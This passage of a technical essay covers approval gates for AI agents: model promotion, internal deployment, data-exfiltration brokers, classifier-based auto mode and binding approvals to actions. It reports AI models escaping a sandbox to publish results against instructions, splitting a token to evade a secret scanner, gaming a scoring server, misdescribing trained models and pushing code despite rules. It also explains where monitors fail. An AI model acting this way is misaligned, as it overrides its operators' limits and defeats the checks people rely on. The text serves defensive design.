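Snapshots and row limits can replace a person's approval for many changes to data, because the system can count what a change affects and can reverse it. They help much less with model promotion, the move of a trained model from experiment to a stage where people, products or other agents rely on it. A promotion may change only one line in a database, but every program that uses the model then gets different answers. Material sent outside is even harder to control, because the recipient's copy is on someone else's computer.

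### From checkpoint to production

Suppose the fine-tuning agent is training a model that separates complaints from praise in an online shop's reviews. The model would typically reach the shop in four steps:

1. The training job saves a checkpoint in the agent's own folder.
2. The agent enters the checkpoint in a model registry, a catalog that stores each model under a name and version number, along with its origin and test scores. Here it becomes version 7 of `review-sorter`.
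3. In a test stage, a separate system runs version 7 on sample reviews without affecting the shop.
4. In production, the shop's own programs start using version 7.

Nobody relies on the model during the first two steps, so the agent can take both without approval, just as it can save a new version of a dataset. Fixed rules may be enough to admit a model to the test stage, but the move to production needs a stronger gate.

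Programs in production often request a model by an alias, a name that points to one version. In an example from Microsoft's guide to the data platform Databricks, a deployment system sets the alias "Champion" on a version after someone has approved it. Moving the alias from version 6 to version 7 takes one short command, but that command promotes version 7 to production, so only the deployment system should have permission to run it.

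The agent that trained a model shouldn't also have permission to promote it. It has usually picked its best checkpoint by comparing scores, so part of the apparent improvement is luck. The scores may also be wrong for more serious reasons. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to game a remote scoring server, and some agents in RSI Arena misdescribed the models they had trained. If such an agent can also promote its model, its mistakes reach the shop directly. Attacks also become easier, because an attacker who misleads that one agent can both corrupt the training data and put the resulting model into use.

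Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles include separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is safer if different people keep them. This separation takes little time for model promotion. Agents may submit hundreds of jobs in a few days, but a team might promote only one model a week, and a person can spend an hour on a weekly decision.

### How registries record an approval

A registry usually stores the approval as a property of the model version, and changing that property can start the deployment. In SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, each version has a fixed number and an approval status. According to Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, versions that come from an automated training pipeline start as `PendingManualApproval`. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* lists what each change of status does in projects that use Amazon's templates:

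| Old status | New status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Approved | SageMaker starts deploying this version |
| Pending | Rejected | Nothing |
| Rejected | Approved | SageMaker starts deploying this version |
| Approved | Rejected | SageMaker starts deploying the latest version that is still approved |

In AWS's sample code, a single call sets a model version's status to `Approved`. An agent with permission to make that call can approve its own model. AWS also suggests having a program set the status based on an evaluation result. That can work well for routine retraining if the agent can't edit the program or the test, but the `Approved` status in the registry doesn't show whether a person looked at the model.

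The table's last row lets the shop return to an earlier version, but this depends on old statuses being correct. Suppose version 5 had a serious fault and the team replaced it with version 6 without changing version 5's status. If version 7 and then version 6 fail, rejecting both would bring back the faulty version 5. The team should therefore reject a bad version even after it has gone out of use.

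In HKU SPACE's *Build an Amazon SageMaker Model Registry approval and promotion workflow*, a data scientist registers a model, and an approver has to release it before it can move to the next environment, such as testing or production. An agent can take the data scientist's place without changing the approver's role.

Databricks builds the approval into a job. As Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* explains, the job starts automatically when someone registers a new version. In its simplest form it works like this:

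1. An evaluation task tests the model and displays the scores on the version's page.
2. An approval task looks for a tag on the version with the value "Approved." There isn't one yet, so the task fails and the job stops.
3. A reviewer reads the scores and clicks a button, which adds the tag and resumes the job.
4. The approval task passes, and a deployment task puts the model into service.

This approval mechanism is still experimental. People can also set the tag by hand, so the gate is only as strong as the control over who may write it. An organization can reserve a tag for one group. For example, it could require `Approval_Legal` from its lawyers and `Approval_Security` from its security team. It could also bar owners from approving their own models. Where agents train the models, the organization should reserve the tag for a group that contains no agents.

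Databricks also warns that the job runs with the credentials of the model's owner, and that anyone who can register a version can make it run arbitrary code. The job is another confused deputy, since an agent with permission to register a model could use it to do anything the owner can, perhaps including setting the approval tag to get around the gate. Databricks recommends running the job under a separate service account with minimal permissions. An operator could also evaluate new versions in a container with no network access, under an account that can't write tags.

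Microsoft's guide recommends automating deployment where possible, with suitable tests, and treats manual approval as an option for teams that need it. This is reasonable when a fixed program retrains the same model on new data every week. An agent that chooses its own data and training method can change the model in ways the test designers didn't expect, so a person should approve at least its first few promotions.

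### What the promotion gate should check

The gate first has to confirm that the model going into production is the one that passed the tests. A version number may not prove this, because the registry entry may only point to a file in ordinary storage, which the agent might be able to overwrite. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, is safer because in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The evaluator records the hash of what it tested, and the deployment system recalculates it and checks that the two match before loading the model. The hash should cover everything that affects the model's behavior, including its settings, standing instructions and any accompanying code.

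The reviewer next checks where the model's data came from, whether the lab had permission to use it, and whether it contained private information or answers to the test. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes a registry that records which experiment and run produced each version. A high score isn't evidence on any of these points. Some PostTrainBench agents generated training data with an API key they had found. Their models might have been good, but a lab could have had legal or contractual reasons not to use them.

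The queue runner should record which data the job used, because the agent wrote the training script and the script could report anything. If the runner gave the job's container read access only to `reviews-v4` and no network connection, the reviewer knows the job could have used only that data and anything the agent put in its own code.

Someone other than the agent should also choose and run the evaluations, and should include at least some examples on which the agent has never received a score. Testing the current production model on the same examples is useful. Suppose version 6 classifies 1,862 of 2,000 reviews correctly, or 93.1%, and version 7 classifies 1,880 correctly, or 94.0%. The 18-review gain might consist of 58 corrected mistakes and 40 new ones. If two equally good models differed on 98 reviews, one would still lead by at least 18 in about 1 test in 12. The 40 new mistakes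 may be more informative than the averages. If most of them are complaints about dangerous products that version 7 has marked as praise, the reviewer should reject the new model.

Finally, the shop needs a way to return to version 6, and someone should practice the switch before it is needed. A staged rollout limits the damage a bad new version can do before the shop switches back. Databricks describes a job that sends a new model 1% of requests, then 10%, checks its performance, and either continues to 100% or returns to the old version.

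Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests a day and version 7 makes a serious error on 1 request in 1,000. In one day at 1% of traffic, version 7 handles 1,000 requests, and the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In one day at 10%, it handles 10,000 requests, and a serious error is almost certain. The stages help only if the shop's measurements detect the error. Returning to version 6 doesn't undo what other programs have already done with version 7's answers, such as closing a complaint without a reply.

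### Internal deployment

A model can do serious damage without reaching a customer. When a company's staff start using a new model for their own work, the model may gain access to source code, shared clusters and colleagues' machines. Internal deployment is therefore a form of promotion and needs its own gate.

OpenAI had to withdraw a model at this stage, after giving staff limited access to it. The general-purpose model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that monitoring of this internal use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case it bypassed a sandbox's restrictions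 to publish its results, and in another it disguised a credential to get it past a scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

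OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Replaying real failures is a good test for a promotion gate because it uses situations the model has encountered. But OpenAI gives no counts, and it designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so success on them is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop new kinds of failure. The model also doesn't always attempt the same action in a replay, because of randomness.

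"Low severity" also deserves some skepticism. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, the model connected to other machines under its user's name without good reason, and tried and failed to connect to colleagues' machines. A gate should grade such actions by what they could have done, because the next attempt might succeed.

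After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at developing future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

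The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, though Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of these waits using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait, if the leading developer kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain.

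Nobody can click through a waiting period as they can an approval, and the wait gives evaluators time to test the model before researchers start to depend on it. But a gate that opened on day 15 regardless of the test results would be weak, so it would be better to require both the wait and a satisfactory evaluation. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that the law require a risk assessment each time a company begins to deploy a new frontier model internally.

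Enforcement is the harder problem. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company follows the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which is exempt as safety or security work. The post compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent. One of the writer's own agents ignored such instructions and twice pushed code to a remote repository.

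A broker could enforce part of the rule by refusing to connect capabilities projects to the new model until the date has passed. An outside evaluator could inspect the broker's records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, might be able to do this, since Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's safety practices. Someone would still have to decide which projects count as capabilities research. A method that makes training cheaper, for example, can help safety researchers and also speed up the next model.

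### Why nobody can recall what an agent sends

OpenAI could withdraw its model because the model was still on OpenAI's machines. If an agent publishes a model's weights on a public site, the company can delete the page, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a model is therefore both a promotion and an external release, so it should have to pass the gates for both.

The same model's unauthorized publication shows how quickly others can use released material. OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub, and the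 model followed those. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then opened the pull request.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. One came from another AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, which found the pull request during an evaluation, used the method and credited the source. The release did little harm because the method was useful and contained no secrets. Closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if it had contained customer records.

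Material sent through other channels is also hard to take back. An email leaves a copy on the recipient's server, which the sender doesn't control. Readers and automated programs can copy a post before its author deletes it, and a public upload is open to anyone who finds the address. A code push is particularly hard to clean up because everyone who clones a repository normally receives its history as well as its current files.

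The owner of a leaked password or key can limit the damage by replacing it at once, so that the stolen copy no longer works. Private code or a customer's medical history can't be replaced this way, so L in the gating rule described earlier is the full harm from the disclosure.

### Destination, content and volume

Before releasing anything, the broker has to work out where it will actually go. For example, `git push origin main` sends the main branch of an agent's code to a repository nicknamed "origin." The repository's full address is in a settings file that the agent can usually edit, so the broker can't tell the destination from the command alone. A push to the lab's private repository is routine, and the lab may even depend on it as a backup, but the same command publishes the lab's code if the address leads to a public repository.

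An allowlist of commands therefore can't make this decision. The broker has to read the address and check with the hosting service whether the repository is public, and it must itself push to the address it checked. Anthropic has added a similar check to auto mode, whose classifier now receives the destination repository's status (public, private or trusted) before a push or pull request runs. The check only covers the repository's status at that time. If someone later makes a private repository public, its contents become public too, so changing a repository's visibility needs its own gate.

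An email address may belong to a mailing list with outside members, or forward its messages to another company. The broker should also look up the final recipients of email, and treat an address as external if it can't determine them.

Next, a program can search outgoing material for passwords and keys, as in GitHub's buffered workflows. For a code push, it has to search every commit that the recipient would receive. If an agent commits a file containing a key and deletes the key in the next commit, the key no longer appears in the current files but remains in the history.

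A scanner of this kind works best against accidents. When one blocked the OpenAI model because of an authentication token, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and had its program reassemble them at runtime, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner.

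A rule that depends on what the agent has already read, like Kaptein and colleagues' policy against data leaks, partly offsets this weakness. Another option is to limit what the agent can write. A template such as "Your order will arrive on [date]," in which the broker itself looks up the date, leaves the agent almost no room to include anything else.

Limits on volume protect large files much better than small ones. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 GB if each parameter uses two bytes. With a limit of 100 MB a day, an agent would need 80 days to send it out, which gives people time to notice. But no practical limit would stop an agent from sending out an access key, which may have only 40 characters, or a list of 10,000 email addresses, which takes up about 250 KB, less than many photographs.

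The broker should also limit the number of messages and recipients. A mistaken email that would be embarrassing if it went to one customer may be a crisis if it goes to 20,000. A limit of 20 external recipients a day would keep the mistake from spreading that far, as long as the broker counts each person on a mailing list as a separate recipient.

### Sending that is never approved automatically

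Agents can send material to the wrong place because the intended one isn't working. In a case inside Anthropic, Claude had to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the action and asked the user what to do next.

Both sites can store a file and produce a link to it, so an agent focused on delivering the report may have seen the public site as a reasonable substitute. A content check might have missed the problem, because the report contained what it should and only the destination was wrong. A broker can make such substitutions less likely by retrying a failed internal upload itself, or by telling the agent to leave the file in its own folder until the drive works again.

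Under Anthropic's rules for auto mode, the classifier should never approve data exfiltration, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Someone who wants to send the material has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as publishing a team's code as open source. But teams do this rarely enough that running one command by hand is a minor inconvenience, and the person who runs it is more likely to think about where the code is going.

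The rule still depends on the classifier recognizing exfiltration. Anthropic lets organizations list their trusted repositories, storage locations and domains, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. This is safer than relying on it to recognize suspicious sites, although an incomplete list will cause false alarms.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, including attempts to send data out. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. Even so, some attempts can get through, so "never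 approve" evidently describes the classifier's aim.

Anthropic recommends deny rules in organization-managed settings for actions that must never run. These rules block an action before it reaches the classifier, and individual developers can't override them. Some of the classifier's own rules are weaker because a developer's exception can cancel the organization's block. A command written in an unexpected form can still get past deny rules. The most dependable protection is to give the agent's container no route to the outside except through the broker. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort in this area into such access boundaries, including controls on outgoing traffic.

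### Sending that can pass without a gate

If every message needed approval, reviewers would spend most of their time on notices that a job had finished. The broker can release a message automatically if the broker itself fixes the destination, every recipient is already allowed to see the contents, and a mistake would do little harm. The table applies these conditions to the review project.

| What the agent sends | Sensible default |
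|---|---|
| A notice to its user's own address that a job has finished | Release |
| A summary of results to the team's internal channel | Release, up to a daily limit |
| Code to its own branch in a listed private repository | Release after a search for secrets |
| An email to a customer | A person, unless the broker fills in a fixed template |
| A public post, or a pull request to a public repository | A person |
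| Private code, customer data or keys to an unlisted destination | Refuse; a person has to send it |

For the first two rows, the operator should put the address in the broker's settings so that the agent supplies only the text. An agent that could enter any address ending in the company's domain might reach a mailing list with outside members. The operator also has to check that the channel has no guests from other companies and doesn't forward messages elsewhere.

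Some material should not be sent even to internal destinations. In one case from Anthropic's log of agents taking more initiative than their users intended, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. The token never left the company, but other people or programs on the cluster might have been able to use it to act as the engineer. The broker should search internal messages and uploads for credentials too, and ask the owner to replace any that have already been sent.

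## Who approves, and whether the approval takes effect

A gate works only if whoever decides to release or refuse an action is usually right and the system then carries out the decision. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026 and found serious failures in both.

### Four ways to decide

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) lists four settings for a broker: refuse every request, apply a written policy, ask a person, or ask a remote service, which could be a classifier model like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. If the broker asks a person and nobody answers in time, it refuses the request.

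| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Instant, and the same every time | Can't judge what the user wanted |
| Person | May know things that no rule covers | Slow, and less careful after many requests |
| Classifier model | Fast, and doesn't get tired | Can misjudge what the user agreed to |
| Refusal when nobody answers | Releases nothing unreviewed | Delays work, and fails when doing nothing is dangerous |

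*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between answering constant prompts and relying on a model reviewer they could barely control. A broker can combine all four deciders by applying the policy first and sending whatever it doesn't settle to the other three.

The policy has to contain firm rules, though, and people are reluctant to write them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model passed to them. The third group first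 wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54%, and the rule-writers 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the simulation, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their few "never" rules blocked everything they covered. The second group's result also depended on people's decisions, because the model had referred all seven excessive actions to them. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since participants might reasonably have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, even though they hadn't requested it.

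Systems commonly refuse unapproved actions by default when an agent runs unattended. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code mode that runs only tools the user has approved in advance. Even in the mode that skips nearly all checks, Claude Code denies the few calls that need a person's answer when it runs unattended.

Suppose an agent asks at 2 a.m. to publish a post. The broker waits 30 minutes for approval, then refuses, and the agent continues with other work. The broker should keep the request so that someone can approve it in the morning, and tell the agent that nobody has answered yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are built to look for another path after a denial. An agent told that its request is still waiting may have less reason to do so.

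Refusal is the wrong default when the request would prevent harm. If an agent asks to stop its own runaway job or to disable a key it has leaked, waiting makes things worse. The operator should allow such actions in advance.

### Approval fatigue and the tester study

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. These rates alone don't prove that users had stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably safe.

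Incident reports provide better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 of them and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains, but the prompt shows only its name.

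Anthropic tried to measure fatigue directly in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

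The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of those they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and had behaved the same way, they would have stopped 6, or about 5%, so someone clicking through prompts is a poor backup for a classifier.

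The study has important limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose from a bad command, and developers working on their own projects might read more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. The commands were clearly dangerous, and a classifier may do worse on ambiguous ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people.

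Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the commands still got past it. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a second, malicious package before the tests.

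Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions also compared manual approval with auto mode. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### How the classifier decides

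By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through the classifier.

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about that action before making the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

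The table gives the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026.

| Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action that went beyond the user's request (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to send data out (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts false alarms from 85 to 4, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about 9 cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

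In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

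*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness, using 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Agents sometimes edited a file that recorded a system's state because the usual command was unavailable. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

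These rates are far worse than Anthropic's because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues don't think the two sets of results contradict each other. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in April. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who gives agents vague instructions. Any reviewer can decide much more easily when the user names the exact branch to delete.

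Sometimes an approver can't tell what a command will do, even from a precise request. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in a container with no network access. A model then receives a short report of the files that changed and the connections the command attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the container to its earlier state.

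Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote an important file. With auto mode, 63% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7% when Caper replaced the classifier. The report also reduced false alarms. Caper's approver blocked 62% of matching tasks with a harmless tool when it judged only the conversation and the command, but 1% when it also had the report. A tool that recognized the test container could behave well there and cause harm later, and Wu and colleagues didn't test such a tool.

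Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers caught little, but they were answering one prompt after another, and the study doesn't show how well people review a single change when they have plenty of time.

### Reviewing jobs instead of commands

People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

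This suggests that people would oversee agents better by reviewing whole jobs than single commands, but Anthropic didn't test whether people notice danger more often in plans. Users may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command.

Approving whole jobs also gives reviewers more time for each decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision on a conventional prompt took 16 seconds. At that rate, 50 prompts take over 13 minutes. A reviewer who saw one job instead could spend all of that time reading its code and checking its data and outputs.

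A reviewer who knows the whole job can also notice problems that no single command reveals. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text leads it to include every line of the invoices in the file it is preparing, `report.csv`. When the agent requests permission to send that file, nothing looks wrong because the auditor is an approved recipient.

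In a test, 80 volunteers used four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
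| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from the added information. The gain from linking the steps was smaller and could be due to chance. Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies used different tasks, but one likely reason for the difference is that half of the requests here were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to stay alert. Reviewers of real jobs would see unsafe requests much less often and would probably miss a larger share of them.

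More information doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps, requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

A queue runner suits whole-job review because the job specification determines what code will run before anyone approves the job. Approving an ordinary plan is a weaker check, since the agent can depart from the plan later. The reviewer should still be able to approve only part of a job. ML Intern doesn't allow this because it applies a single decision to all pending actions. An unexpected side effect needs its own decision, even if someone has approved the rest of the job.

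### When the decision doesn't control the action

A good decision is useless if the system doesn't enforce it. In their November audit, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked whether approved actions happened and rejected ones didn't. They looked for failures in the model, the software that pauses and resumes it, and workflows people had built around models.

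The model test used simulated customer service tasks for an online shop, such as cancelling orders. Each of three models was tested on 100 situations twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the rejected actions. In one of the seven failures, a user had approved two cancellations, but the model cancelled one order and then asked again about the other. A few failures were more defensible, such as one where the model had found a price difference and asked the user to confirm the exchange.

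The software around the model caused bigger problems. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, can pause a task while a person decides and then restore it. In one set of tests, it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, though it correctly blocked all 672 rejected ones. It had stored the approvals, but after certain pauses in tasks with parallel or branching steps, it didn't put the approved step back on its schedule. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions took place.

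The researchers built these cases from only 42 proposed actions, repeated under different conditions, so the 50% describes how a bug behaved in their tests, not how often CrewAI's users lose an approved action. Google's Agent Development Kit had a similar fault. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, only one took effect, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the person approved them in separate replies, both took effect.

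Whether a lost approval is harmless depends on the action. If a company approves removing two former employees' access and the system removes it for only one, the other can still log in. The approval screen might show both decisions as complete.

The opposite failure appeared in n8n, a tool for connecting online services into automatic workflows. Deng and colleagues tested 100 publicly shared workflows and could compare approval with rejection in 59. Four of those mishandled a rejection. Three didn't check which button the person had clicked, so after a rejection one still sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but then wrote "Approved" in the record. The researchers had chosen workflows with approval steps that were easy to interpret, so the 7% failure rate may not hold for n8n workflows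 in general.

All four had an approval step, so a check for that step alone would have passed them. An operator should test both approving and refusing a request before relying on a gate, and look at the email account or database itself to see what happened.

An approval can also stay in effect after the conditions it depended on no longer hold. In a simulated bank, Deng and colleagues had a user approve a transfer on condition that a set reserve stayed in the account. For example, a $600 transfer from an account holding $1,000 would leave $400, enough to cover a $300 reserve. But if another payment of $200 goes through first, the transfer would leave only $200. With Agno, another agent framework, the transfer went ahead in all four such cases for each model, breaking the condition.

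In another test, the user sent a message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving a different one. Agno carried out the first transfer before it processed the message. It had stored the approval separately from the conversation, so the message didn't cancel it.

### Binding an approval to one action

The remedy is to bind each approval to the exact action that the person reviewed. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, take this principle from European payment rules, under which the code a customer uses to confirm an online payment must be valid only for the amount and recipient the customer saw. An approval given to an agent should also work only once and expire.

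Four of the eight agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues could test against this standard didn't meet it, because something could change the action between approval and execution.

The exact action includes more than the command. A broker should record:

- the arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the version number of a model
- the payload, meaning the content itself, such as the email's text and attachments or the model's files
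- the state that made the action acceptable, such as the account balance or the version now in production.

A hash, the short fingerprint used earlier to identify a model's files, is a convenient way to record a large payload. For a command such as `make clean`, the payload has to include the project file that determines what the command deletes.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a component that holds the credential for an irreversible action and checks the approval just before acting. They point out that a log entry that reads "Alice approved" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify what she approved or under which policy. Their component compares the stored approval with the pending action, the policy version and the steps the workflow has followed. If anything doesn't match, it blocks the action and can request a new review.

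A broker could apply this to the promotion of version 7 of `review-sorter`, the model that sorts an online shop's reviews:

1. The agent asks to replace version 6 with version 7. The broker writes the approval screen from the request itself, not from the agent's description of it.
2. A reviewer approves. The broker stores the decision with version 7's hash, the fact that version 6 is in production, the policy version, and an expiry time of 6 p.m.
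3. Just before acting, the broker calculates the hash again and checks that version 6 is still in production, the policy hasn't changed, and the approval hasn't expired.
4. If everything matches, the broker makes the change with its own credential, confirms that the shop is now using version 7, and marks the action as done.

If a colleague has meanwhile replaced version 6 with an urgent repair, the check in step 3 fails and the broker requests approval again. Without this check, the broker would act on the old approval and remove the repair.

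These checks stop outdated approvals, but they don't prevent approved work from getting lost. For that, the broker needs a ledger, a lasting list of what people have approved and what has happened. Deng and colleagues define the pending work as

P(τ) = A<sub>latest(τ)</sub> \ done(τ)

Here τ is the record of everything that has happened so far, A<sub>latest(τ)</sub> is the set of actions the most recent decision authorizes, and done(τ) is the set of actions that have demonstrably taken effect. The backslash means "except," so the pending work is everything people currently approve of except what is already done.

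Suppose the agent asks to promote version 7 and to delete `reviews-v3`, an old dataset.

| Event | Currently approved | Done | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves both | Promote, delete | Nothing | Promote, delete |
| The promotion takes effect | Promote, delete | Promote | Delete |
| The reviewer withdraws approval for the deletion | Promote | Promote | Nothing |

If the broker crashes after the promotion, it can read the ledger on restart and find the deletion still pending. CrewAI lacked this last step, since it had saved the approvals but no longer treated the work as unfinished. If the reviewer withdraws the deletion before the restart, the broker finds nothing pending and does not delete the dataset.

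The formula covers only work that should happen. The broker also needs a list of refused actions so it can check that none took effect. It also has to recheck the conditions of each pending action before resuming it, because an approved transfer, for example, may no longer leave enough money in the account.

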